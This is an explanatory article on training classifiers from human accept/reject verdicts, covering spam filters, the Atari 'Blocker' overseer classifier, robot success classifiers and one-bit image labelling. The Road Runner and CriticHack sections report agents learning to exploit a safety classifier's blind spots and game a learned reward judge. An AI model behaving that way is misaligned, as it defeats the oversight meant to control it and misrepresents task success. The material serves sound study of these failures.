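# Training Classifiers on Human Accept and Reject Feedback

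## What an accept or reject verdict tells a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of classes. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from wanted mail, banks use them to sort loan applicants by risk, and nature apps use them to name the bird in a photograph. Most classifiers learn from examples, and someone has to label each example with its correct class, which takes time and sometimes expertise. It is often easier to get a yes or no from people, such as when a user clicks "report spam" or a programmer dismisses a line of code an assistant suggested.

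A verdict is a person's accept or reject judgement on one item. A full label gives the item's correct class, whatever the machine guessed or did. Verdicts are quicker to give. In *One-bit Supervision for Image Classification*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2020) had three people check a machine's guesses on 100 photographs from the ImageNet collection. Each check took 2.72 seconds on average, while finding the right class among 1,000 takes about a minute. ImageNet was itself built using verdicts. According to Hu, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Active Learning with Partial Feedback*, its makers used an image search to gather candidate pictures for each class, then asked crowd-workers yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a Burmese cat in this image?"

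### Scores, loss and thresholds

A spam filter with two classes, spam and good mail, can show how training works. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, starts from a training set, a collection of items that each have a full label. The designer turns every email into numbers, called features. Here, x₁ is the number of sales phrases in the email ("act now", "free gift"), and x₂ is 1 if the sender is in the recipient's address book and 0 if not. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total z, and converts z into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

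Suppose training has produced z = 1.2x₁ − 3x₂ − 1, where x₁ is the number of sales phrases in an email and x₂ is 1 if the sender is a friend and 0 if not. An email from a stranger with two sales phrases then has z = 1.4, which gives a spam probability of 0.80. The same email from a friend has z = −1.6 and a probability of 0.17. A neural network computes z in many more steps, but for a two-class problem it usually converts z to a probability in the same way.

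Training is the search for weights whose probabilities fit the labels. The usual measure of misfit is the log loss, or cross-entropy, which Google's *Logistic regression*, a page from its machine-learning course, defines in this way (with p here for the predicted probability):

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i\log(p_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

N is the number of labelled emails, yᵢ is 1 if email i is spam and 0 if it is good, and pᵢ is the filter's probability that email i is spam. Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each email. If the email that scored 0.80 is spam, its loss is −ln 0.80, or 0.22. If it is good, its loss is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. A good email that scored 0.99 would have a loss of 4.61, so confident mistakes add a lot to the average loss. The training algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers this average.

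The email service still has to turn the probability into a decision. For this it sets a threshold, the score above which an email goes to the spam folder. Spam that gets into the inbox is a miss (a bad item that is accepted), and a good email in the spam folder is a false alarm (a good item that is rejected). The miss rate is the share of bad items accepted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good items rejected. Here are five invented emails under two thresholds:

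| Email | Score | Full label | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake lottery prize | 0.99 | spam | spam folder | spam folder |
| Offer of pills | 0.80 | spam | spam folder | inbox (miss) |
| Shop newsletter the recipient signed up for | 0.60 | good | spam folder (false alarm) | inbox |
| Fake invoice | 0.30 | spam | inbox (miss) | inbox (miss) |
| Note from a colleague | 0.02 | good | inbox | inbox |

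Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate from one in two to zero but increases the miss rate from one in three to two in three. No threshold gets all five right. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* warns against the seemingly natural threshold of 0.5 when one kind of error is worse than the other or when one class is rare.

If the scores are calibrated, the service can work out the threshold from how bad each kind of error is. scikit-learn's guide *Probability calibration* calls a classifier well calibrated if about 80% of the items it scores near 0.8 belong to the class, and likewise for other scores. If losing a good email is 19 times as bad as having to delete a spam, the two risks balance at a calibrated score of 0.95 (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1), so 0.95 is the right threshold. A filter can rank emails sensibly and still be badly calibrated. Naive Bayes, an older and simpler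 method, tends to push its probabilities towards 0 or 1, as scikit-learn notes, and with such scores a threshold of 0.95 would mark more good emails as spam than the service expected.

### What the person is judging

In the simplest case, the verdict is about the item itself. A person who answers "Is this spam?" is judging the email, regardless of what the filter predicted. If the answer is correct, it is a full label and can be used directly in the log loss.

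The verdict may instead be about the classifier's predicted class, as when a bird app shows a photograph with the question "Is this a heron?" How much information the answer gives depends on the number of classes. If the app covers only herons and egrets, "no" means egret, so either correct answer gives a full label. If the app covers 200 species, "yes" still gives a full label, but "no" only rules out herons and leaves 199 candidates.

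Hu, Lipton and colleagues call the set of classes not yet ruled out a partial label, and compute the loss from the total probability the classifier gives those classes. After a "no" to heron, the loss on the photograph is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of heron. With two classes, 1 − p is the probability of egret, so this is the ordinary log loss. With 200 classes, training moves probability away from heron, but the verdict doesn't indicate which of the other 199 classes should receive it.

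Finally, a person may judge something that the machine has made or proposes to do, such as an answer, a piece of code or a move in a game. In *FRESH* (2020), a method for training agents with human feedback, a person marks an action in a given situation as good or bad, and a two-class classifier learns from the marks by cross-entropy. Mathematically, this is the same problem as the spam filter, with a situation and an action in place of the email. A correct verdict is a full label if the classifier only has to learn whether a proposal is acceptable. A rejection is much less informative if the machine has to learn what to do, because it rules out only one of what may be an enormous number of possible actions or answers. Some systems let the user do more than reject. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) mentions a document-search tool whose users can accept a result,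 reject it or give it their own label.

### How verdicts differ from full labels

A verdict may carry less information than a full label, since a yes-or-no answer holds at most one bit. Lucas, Whitaker and Havens (2023), in *Online learning with binary feedback for multi-class problems*, trained classifiers using only "correct" and "incorrect" as feedback. Their models learned faster per human interaction but reached a lower peak accuracy. Even in two-class problems, where an accurate verdict reveals the full label, people could often give more information than they are asked for. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, simulated annotators who taught a classifier whether words have positive or negative connotations. Reaching 75% accuracy took 1,310 yes-or-no labels, or 191 rounds in which the annotator ranked four words and marked where the positive ones ended. Real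 people needed about 17 seconds for each ranking and a little over 4 for each label, so ranking saves roughly 40% of human time, much less than the drop in the number of questions suggests.

Unlike a full label, a verdict depends on what the model guessed. If the app guesses "heron" for a photograph of a sparrow, the resulting record is only "not a heron", which is of little use to a better model that already rules out herons. Acceptances are also skewed toward easy images, because that is where Hu, Xie and colleagues found most correct guesses fall, and these images add little to what the model can already do. People's standards may also change as they work with the machine. *FRESH* allows for an operator whose expectations of the agent change over time, so an action accepted in the first hour could be rejected in the third.

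Some cases get no verdict. Few people go through their spam folder, so a filter gets little correction on the mail it has hidden. A bank does not find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, a problem called selective labels. People also skip items, and the operator in *FRESH* can answer "not sure" or pass. Cormack and Kołcz (2009) warn in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that if silence counts as approval, so that every unreported email is labeled good, the labels may contain even more errors than the answers people give when asked directly.

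Those direct answers are far from perfect, because a verdict records somebody's judgement, which may be wrong. Cormack and Kołcz had two sets of labels for the same 80,476 emails. The organisers of TREC, a series of evaluations for search and filtering software, had carefully classified the messages under a written definition of spam, and volunteers on the web had later classified them for a separate project. If the organisers' labels are taken as the truth, the volunteers called 3,596 of 34,208 good emails spam (a false-alarm rate of 10.5%) and 1,939 of 46,268 spam emails good (a miss rate of 4.2%). The volunteers were reading other people's mail, from the energy company Enron, and recipients would presumably do better on their own. Still, the best filters had an overall error rate of about 0.5% on such mail when trained on accurate labels, so the volunteers' verdicts were much less accurate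 than the software they might be used to train. When the two error rates are known, training can partly correct for them.

### Predicting the verdict and predicting the truth

An accept or reject verdict can differ from the truth, so whoever trains a classifier has to decide which of the two it should predict. The newsletter in the table shows how much they can differ.

Suppose a shop sends this newsletter to 100 customers who signed up for it, and 60 of them have grown tired of it. Those 60 press "report spam" because the button is easier to reach than the unsubscribe link. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (Yih, McCann and Kołcz, 2007) describes this habit as common, and ClickZ's *Why Easy Unsubscribing Really Is Better* reports an industry survey in which 20 percent of respondents admitted to it. Under the TREC definition, spam comes from a sender who has no current relationship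 with the recipient, so the newsletter is good mail for all 100 customers.

If we train the filter on the reports and count the 40 silent customers as acceptances, the average loss on the newsletter is −[0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p)], which is lowest at p = 0.6, the score in the table. This score is a perfectly calibrated forecast of what customers will do, since 60% of them report the email, but it is badly wrong as the probability that the newsletter is spam, which is 0. More data of the same kind would not help, because a million customers with the same habits would still produce a score of 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter would also keep the newsletter from the 40 people who want it.

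The right target depends on what the classifier is for. There is a good case for training a single-inbox filter to predict the verdict, because the tired customer does want the newsletter gone, whether or not it meets the definition of spam. A filter that serves everyone cannot follow every verdict, because users disagree. Yih and colleagues cite an estimate that two-thirds of users like to get unsolicited commercial email from firms they have already dealt with, while the other third consider it spam. They call this kind of mail gray mail. To find it, they looked for mass mailings that between 20% and 80% of the recipients' labels marked as spam. They trained one filter for gray mail and another for the rest. With a rather crude gray-mail detector, this achieved a modest reduction in missed spam of roughly 2% to 6% at low false-alarm rates.

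In other applications the classifier is meant to reproduce human judgement, so it needs people's verdicts on the actual question rather than factual labels. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. One group of participants noted whether certain features were present, such as high sugar in a meal. Another group saw the rule and judged whether the item broke it. Any listed feature counted as a violation, so the two groups should have agreed. But in all four settings the feature answers implied more violations than people found when they judged items against the rule directly, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs. Models trained on the feature answers also found too many violations.

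The choice of target matters for testing as much as for training. Cormack and Kołcz see nothing wrong with training a filter on ordinary users' verdicts, mistakes included, since that is what a filter gets in real use, but they object to using those verdicts to measure its accuracy. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% could have a measured error rate anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%. A filter with twice the true error rate could have a measured rate of 5% and so appear to be the better one.

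## Copying a person who blocks a game-playing agent's moves

The most direct use of accept and reject verdicts is to train a classifier to predict a person's verdicts, then let it take over from the person. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this in *Trial without Error* (2017) with programs learning to play Atari games. Their networks were tiny by today's standards, but roboticists still work on the problems the team ran into, and classifiers that answer some permission prompts in place of an AI agent's user are based on the same idea.

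The programs were reinforcement-learning agents, which receive the screen image, choose an action, and over time learn to favour actions that lead to more points. Such agents usually learn that an action is harmful only by trying it, which is fine in a video game but not in a car. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could learn a task without any catastrophes if a person blocked every catastrophic action before it took effect.

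Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers picked one for each game. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level, which mostly happens when the Coyote catches the Road Runner. Changing the agent's action at the last moment averts any of these, so the overseer had to recognise danger but didn't need to be good at the game.

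### From the overseer to the Blocker

The experiment had three phases. In the first, which lasted about four and a half hours, one of the researchers acted as overseer and watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Each time the agent proposed an action, the overseer either let it through or blocked it. When the overseer blocked an action, the software sent the game a safe action instead and penalized the agent. It stored each screen and proposed action with a binary label for whether the overseer had blocked it. Treating every unblocked action as accepted is safer here than in a spam filter, because the overseer was looking at every frame, but an action the overseer should have blocked and missed still got the wrong label.

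In the second phase, the researchers paused the game and trained a classifier, the Blocker. It was a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images. Given the screen and a proposed action, it scored from 0 to 1 how likely the action was to be catastrophic. Training minimised the log loss, with y = 1 for a blocked action and y = 0 for an allowed one. In the third phase, the Blocker replaced the overseer and the game ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours.

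The Blocker did not have to learn what the agent should do instead. In Pong, the researchers replaced every blocked action with "up". In Space Invaders, they kept the agent's move but removed the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again until the Blocker allowed its action, and the Blocker always allowed the action with the lowest danger score.

Blocks were rare, which makes training harder. In Pong, there was one catastrophic action for every 166 observations. A network that scored every action 1/166, whatever was on the screen, would have an average log loss of only 0.037. With a threshold of 0.5, it would be right 99.4% of the time but never block anything. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues therefore reweighted the examples so that blocked and allowed actions had equal total weight in the loss. At Pong's ratio, each blocked action would count 165 times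 as much as an allowed one. A network that ignored the screen would then have a loss of at least 0.69, so learning to tell blocked actions from allowed ones could reduce the loss much more.

Reweighting leaves the scores uncalibrated. At the same ratio, an action with a true 1-in-166 chance of being catastrophic would get a score of 0.5, so the service's method, which computes a threshold from how bad each kind of error is, doesn't work without a correction. The researchers set the threshold by trial. Because a miss lets a catastrophe happen and a false alarm only blocks a harmless move, they suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many safe actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

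### Results in the three games

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the overseer and then the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, which was still well short of the goal.

The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents it had never overseen. These agents had different designs, and the researchers had previously rewarded one of them for entering the forbidden zone. This is good evidence that the Blocker had learned the rule itself, though "don't go near the bottom of the screen" is a very simple visual rule.

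To test whether a well-trained agent still needs a Blocker, Saunders and colleagues trained other agents with large penalties for catastrophes but stopped blocking them after the human phase. These agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped having them. In Pong, the cause seems to have been catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses something it learned earlier as it keeps training. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and 0.3. Agents under the Blocker attempted 0.012 catastrophes per game while they were still learning and 0.003 once the researchers switched learning off. The attempts disappeared only when the agent also stopped choosing its actions partly at random.

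Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain from dying. A death at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of the first level, where an unskilled agent earns more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths low for a long time, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight. Videos showed that the agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. This position looked different from the others, and the Blocker was presumably trained on few or no examples like it.

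This is a case of distribution shift, in which the data a classifier is used on differs from its training data. The cause is often an outside change, such as new lighting or a new kind of spam, but here it was the agent's own learning, which makes the shift worse than a random one. An agent that tries many ways of dying gets a penalty for each one the Blocker stops and extra points for each one the Blocker misses, so training steers the agent towards the misses. A low miss rate on the overseer's data is therefore weak evidence of a low miss rate later.

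The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. A few wrong labels can matter a lot when one class is rare. If the Pong overseer had overlooked 12 of 120 catastrophes, only 0.06% of the labels would be wrong, but a tenth of the catastrophes would be labeled "safe". Checking labels is easier if one begins with the frames where the trained network's prediction differs from the recorded label, as the researchers did.

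### Why a better agent is harder to supervise

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour with a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

The total time a person spends watching is C = t × ρ × N, where t is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see in training. In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

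The ratio was that low only because the agent was a beginner. After about 200,000 frames, it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone most of the time, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent this good, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching. The overseer would have waited about 22 hours for each new example of a catastrophe, compared with about two minutes with the beginner.

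A safer agent gives its overseer fewer actions to reject, so the classifier has less to learn from. The overseer still needs the classifier then, because the forgetting in Pong shows that a good agent can become dangerous again. The agent may also avoid a danger that the Blocker hasn't learned to recognise. In Space Invaders, after the overseer had blocked a few shots at the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it, where it could fire without a penalty, and hardly ever went under the other two barriers. The researchers estimated that they would need 70 hours of labelling to see enough shots at those two, so they started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right.

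The rarity of catastrophes also makes testing harder. Even if the researchers had kept all 120 Pong catastrophes for a test and the Blocker had caught every one, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 catastrophes without a miss. At the better agent's rate, seeing that many would take more than seven years of watching.

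An agent that learns slowly can also need a person to oversee it for a long time because some dangers appear only late in a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can fall off ledges in many rooms, agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. The researchers estimated that a person would need at least a year to oversee that. To reduce the labour, they suggested classifiers that learn from fewer examples, agents that look for catastrophes early in training, and systems that ask for a person only when the agent is near danger or somewhere unfamiliar. Robotics researchers have since adopted versions of all three.

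### Success and failure classifiers in robotics

A robot learning by reinforcement needs a signal that it has completed its task. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system with a separate classifier trained for each task, such as pushing a memory card into its slot. The robot gets its reward only when the classifier uses camera images to classify the task as complete.

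To train the classifier, an operator steers the robot by remote control and collects about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. This takes around five minutes, or 0.25 seconds × 6 × 200 = 300 seconds in the labour formula. The low ratio of 6 accounts for most of the saving over Pong. The operator can produce successes and failures on purpose, while the Pong overseer had to wait for the agent to make a mistake. The resulting classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate on test images. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of robot training, after which the robots succeeded in every test. Staging would be a poor way to gather examples of a robot hurting someone. It also covers only the situations people think of, and the researchers sometimes had to collect more images where the classifier made errors.

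Classifiers now need fewer examples partly because they can build on networks already trained on other images. *PAKT* (2026), a method for teaching robots assembly tasks, leaves such a network unchanged and trains only a small classifier on top of it for each task. An attempt counts as a success if its score is above 0.85. Like the low threshold on the Blocker's danger score, this high threshold on a success score reduces the number of bad items accepted.

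The closest recent counterpart of the Blocker is *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026), from the company Chef Robotics. In it, a two-armed robot makes sandwiches while an operator watches and takes over when something goes wrong. The station already records when the operator is in control, so each takeover gives a rejection without extra labelling. Because people react late, the researchers mark the robot's behaviour as bad from 1.5 seconds before each takeover. They leave out the few seconds before that, when it is unclear whether the mistake has begun.

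They compared a mistake detector trained only on hand-marked mistakes with one that also learned from takeovers, using a set of 134 runs with 333 takeovers. On runs held back for testing, the takeover data increased the share of mistakes flagged before the operator reacted from 35% to 95%. Average precision, which summarises how many flags are correct across all thresholds, rose from 0.38 to 0.82. Both detectors had a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame. At two frames a second, that is six wrongly flagged frames a minute, which is tolerable for an alert but probably not for a system that stops the robot. The test treated takeovers as the true mistakes, so it measured how well the detector predicts when the operator will take over, and it covered only one task at one station. This robot still made plenty of mistakes to learn from, with about two and a half takeovers per run, but a better robot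 would make fewer, so examples would be rare again.

People sometimes intervene even when the robot is not wrong. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots and tended to intervene when progress stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant and task. People may therefore take over because the robot is too slow or because they would do the task differently, and a classifier trained on takeovers learns these cases along with the robot's real mistakes. The Pong overseers had an easier job because they had written the rule they were enforcing.

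It takes less work to give a single verdict on the whole attempt. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, from the company Physical Intelligence, recorded whether each attempt at tasks such as folding laundry or making espresso had succeeded, and sometimes had an expert correct the robot along the way. They used these records to train a network to predict, at each moment, how close the robot is to finishing. They divided the possible values into 201 ranges and trained with cross-entropy, so the network is effectively a classifier with 201 classes. A sudden drop in the predicted value suggests a mistake. Robots trained with the network's help failed about half as often on some of the hardest tasks. Sa and colleagues object that one verdict on a minute-long attempt doesn't show when things went wrong, and that treating every frame of a failed attempt as bad trains a network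 to predict failure even when the robot is working well. Amin and colleagues could rely on a very large dataset to overcome this, with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations for the first stage of training, but a small company with one sandwich station doesn't have that much data.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the time people spend watching. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, trained a network to predict when an expert would step in, so that the agent asks for help only then. In a driving simulator, with 2,000 steps of expert attention, their agent completed 82% of test drives. An agent whose expert watched all the time and chose when to intervene completed 61% with the same amount of attention. The experts were themselves trained networks, so how well this works with people is not yet known. *UniIntervene*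 (2026) reports that, on a real robot arm, an automated supervisor reduced human interventions by 57% compared with HIL-SERL and raised the average success rate. These methods reduce the human labor needed, but they do not meet the 2017 standard, because guaranteeing no catastrophes requires that the system deciding when to call a person never miss one.

### Updating the classifier during training

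The Blocker was not retrained after it took over, and neither were the first success classifiers for robots. Even a small error rate can produce many false successes when a robot checks for success many times a second. If a classifier wrongly accepts 1% of unfinished states, and its errors are independent, an attempt with 100 checks has a 63% chance of ending in a false success. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, note that classifiers with 95% precision before use can still make many errors once the robot starts learning. They let the operator correct wrong classifications with a foot pedal during training and retrain the classifier whenever new corrections come in, which makes the 2017 relabelling exercise a routine part of training.

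*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how much updating the classifier can help. An operator confirms successes as they happen, and these confirmations are the positive examples. All other frames count as provisional failures, even those the classifier scored as successes, so it isn't trained to repeat its own mistakes. A new version is used only if it passes a test on held-back examples. The robot gets a reward only after two consecutive frames score above 0.95.

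In one task, a robot arm pushed a piece of candy while the researchers changed the scene twice. The updated classifier's agreement with the operator's labels dropped after each change and then recovered, ending at about 96%. A fixed classifier fell to about 46%, roughly chance on the balanced samples. This was a single training run, and the samples could include frames from the classifier's training data, so 96% is probably too high. These problems are less likely to explain the fixed classifier's drop. However, the researchers made the changes to the scene themselves, so the run didn't test the classifier against a robot that had learned to get around it.

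Confirmations bring their own error, because operators sometimes forget to confirm a success. Zhang and colleagues describe this as

$$P(\text{confirmed}) = q \times P(\text{success})$$

where q is the probability that the operator confirms a success. If q is 0.8, a calibrated forecast of confirmation never goes above 0.8, even when success is certain. A constant q at least leaves the ranking of situations intact. If operators confirm less often in some scenes than in others, the ranking can be wrong as well. The method accepts these false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, since a false success ends the attempt and rewards the robot for work it has not done.

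### Robots that learn the classifier's mistakes

The Road Runner problem still occurs. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a large model that estimates from camera images whether a robot has succeeded. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. When they instead used the simulator's record of success as the reward, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

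On the usual measure of accuracy, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. Most of the failures were easy to recognise because little happened in them. When the failure was an attempt on the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

The effect on the robot follows from how this kind of training works. If training is also designed to keep the robot close to its original behaviour, the best new behaviour gives each outcome x the probability

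$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where r is the score and β sets how strongly training holds the robot to its old behaviour. An outcome becomes more common if it scores well compared with what the robot was doing before, whether or not it is correct. Here is an example with the robot's actual starting rates, invented scores and β = 0.5:

| Outcome | Before training | Score | After training |
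|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right drawer | 17% | 0.6 | 30% |
| Opens the wrong drawer | 14% | 0.6 | 25% |
| Fails in some other way | 69% | 0.1 | 45% |

On a physical robot, successes rose from 10.8% of attempts to 17.5%, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2%. Someone who looked only at the success rate would conclude that training had gone well. Both outcomes became more common because fewer attempts achieved little.

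In this case, the researchers fixed the problem without collecting new verdicts. They re-rendered the images with every object the instruction had not named back in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. After training on scores from these images, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts and the right one in 18.3%. This fix requires knowing what kind of mistake to look for, which the Road Runner researchers learned only by watching videos of the agent.

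There is still little general evidence on how far a robot can train against a learned judge before the scores become meaningless. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 150 systems for judging robot behaviour and called this question "largely undeveloped" in robotics. They note that a judge's errors tend to average out when it only selects training examples, but that a single kind of wrongly accepted behaviour can ruin it as a reward. They propose scoring the robot before and after training with other judges not used in training, and reporting how much of the improvement appears in those judges' scores.

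## Answering yes or no to a guessed image label

A robot's success classifier has only two classes, so a correct verdict gives it a full label. An image classifier may have 100 or 1,000 classes, and a rejection rules out only one of them. In 2020, Hu, Xie and colleagues tested whether verdicts could still replace most of the full labels in such a classifier's training set. Their network guessed the class of each image once. A "yes" gave the image a full label, and a "no" gave it a negative label, meaning that it does not belong to the guessed class. The researchers called this one-bit supervision. Image classifiers have improved much since then, but the experiment is still useful because it compares verdicts and full labels on the same images with the same budget.

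### The information in an answer

The researchers counted the budget in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Finding one of 100 equally likely classes takes log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. An answer about a single guess gives, on average,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where p is the probability that the guess is right. If the guess is right half the time, the answer is worth 1 bit. At 90% it is worth only 0.47, because the answer is nearly always the expected "yes". At 1%, the success rate of a random guess among 100 classes, it is worth 0.08.

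A good guess also makes a full label less informative. If the network gives one class a probability of 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 99, a full label adds 1.13 bits of information on average but uses 6.64 bits of the budget. That is 0.17 bits of information per bit of budget, compared with 0.47 for a yes-or-no answer. In an extended version of the work from 2023, Hu, Xie and colleagues proved that with 100 classes, a yes-or-no answer provides more information per bit of budget whenever the guess has at least a 28% chance of being right. The method starts with some full labels because an untrained network's guesses would fall far short of that. However, the proof concerns uncertainty about the labels, and an image's label can become certain without the classifier learning much from it.

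### 3,000 labels and 47,000 answers

One of the three test collections was CIFAR100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. The network trained the usual way got 10,000 full labels, a total of 66,400 bits of information. The other network got 3,000 full labels and 47,000 yes-or-no answers, a total of 66,900 bits. Both also learned from the images that had no full label.

The researchers trained the network in stages, starting with the 3,000 full labels, which gave it a test accuracy of 51.47%. This network guessed the classes of 27,000 more images, and the researchers retrained it using the answers. The improved network then guessed the remaining 20,000 before a final round of training. Each image gets only one guess, so it helps to save some images for a better network. When the first network guessed all 47,000, it got 23,200 right, and the final accuracy was 71.13%.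 With two stages, 25,300 guesses were correct and the accuracy was 73.76%. A third stage raised the accuracy to 74.72%.

To learn from images without full labels, the researchers used an existing method called Mean-Teacher. It keeps two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, and adds different random noise to each. Training adjusts the student's weights θ, while the teacher's weights θ′ are a running average of the student's. The loss is

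$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{full labels}}\left[\ell(y, f(x;\theta))\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{all images}}\left[\,|f(x;\theta') - f(x;\theta)|^2\,\right]$$

Here f(x; θ) is the student's list of class probabilities for image x, y is the correct class, and ℓ is the cross-entropy. The second term, the consistency loss, is the squared difference between the two copies' probabilities, weighted by λ. This loss requires no labels, so every image can contribute to it.

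The consistency loss can't correct a wrong answer that the student and teacher share. Suppose both give a photograph of an egret probabilities of 0.5 for heron, 0.3 for egret and 0.2 for stork. The difference is zero, so this term doesn't change the student. After a "no" to heron, the researchers set the teacher's raw score for heron to a large negative number, a method they called negative label suppression. When the scores are converted to probabilities, heron gets practically zero and the other labels rise in proportion to their earlier probabilities, to 0.6 for egret and 0.4 for stork. The squared difference is now 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and training moves the student towards the teacher's corrected probabilities.

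### Why the confirmed guesses were not enough

The other two collections were Mini-ImageNet, with 50,000 training images in 100 classes, and the standard ImageNet set, with about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, 30,000 full labels and 977,000 answers replaced 128,000 full labels. These are the percentages of test images that each network classified correctly:

| Training information | CIFAR100 | Mini-ImageNet | ImageNet |
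|---|---|---|---|
| Full labels only | 69.76 | 41.06 | 58.16 |
| Fewer full labels, plus confirmed guesses | 69.39 | 39.68 | 55.64 |
| The same, plus negative labels | 73.76 | 45.54 | 60.40 |

The confirmed guesses alone did slightly worse than the full labels on CIFAR100 and clearly worse on the other two datasets. On CIFAR100, the network had 28,300 correct labels instead of 10,000, but most of the extra labels went to easy images that it could already classify. The 10,000 full labels also covered images that the network would have got wrong.

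Adding the negative labels raised accuracy by 4.37, 5.86 and 4.76 points. The final networks beat those trained only on full labels by 4.00, 4.48 and 2.24 points. Each "no" ruled out only one class in 100, but it corrected an actual mistake because that class was the network's top prediction. A negative label for a random class would usually rule out one to which the network already assigned a low probability.

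Hu, Xie and colleagues also tried asking about the hardest images, those where the network's top score was lowest. On CIFAR100, the network guessed only 18,000 of these correctly, compared with 25,300 for random images and 30,900 for the easiest ones. Yet choosing hard images gave the best final accuracy, at 74.96%, compared with 73.76% for random images and 74.23% for the easiest. On Mini-ImageNet, where the first network was right only 22% of the time, choosing hard images reduced the final accuracy from 45.54% to 42.57%. A weak network gets so many rejections on hard images that it gains few full labels.

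The method also depends on having enough full labels at the start. When the researchers started with 1,000 full labels instead of 3,000 on CIFAR100, final accuracy fell to 65.06%, below the 69.76% from full labels alone. The same happened on the other two collections when they cut the initial labels to a third.

### What an answer costs

Bits are a poor measure of human effort, so the case for yes-or-no answers also depends on how long people take to give them. An answer took 2.72 seconds in the researchers' timing test, while a full label takes about a minute according to earlier work they cite. At these speeds, the 128,000 full labels would take about 2,130 hours, and the combination of 30,000 full labels and 977,000 answers would take about 1,240. The combination would save roughly 40% of the time and still produce the better classifier.

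The time saved is less certain with fewer classes. On CIFAR100, 47,000 yes-or-no answers replaced 7,000 full labels, which saves time only if a full label takes more than 6.7 times as long as an answer. *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2025) cites timings that Joshi and colleagues published in 2010, in which a full label among 50 classes took 11.7 seconds and a yes-or-no answer took 1.6, a ratio of 7.3. If the ratio is similar for 100 classes, the 47,000 answers and the 7,000 labels take about the same time. However, people in the 2010 experiment answered whether two images showed the same class, not whether a guessed label was correct.

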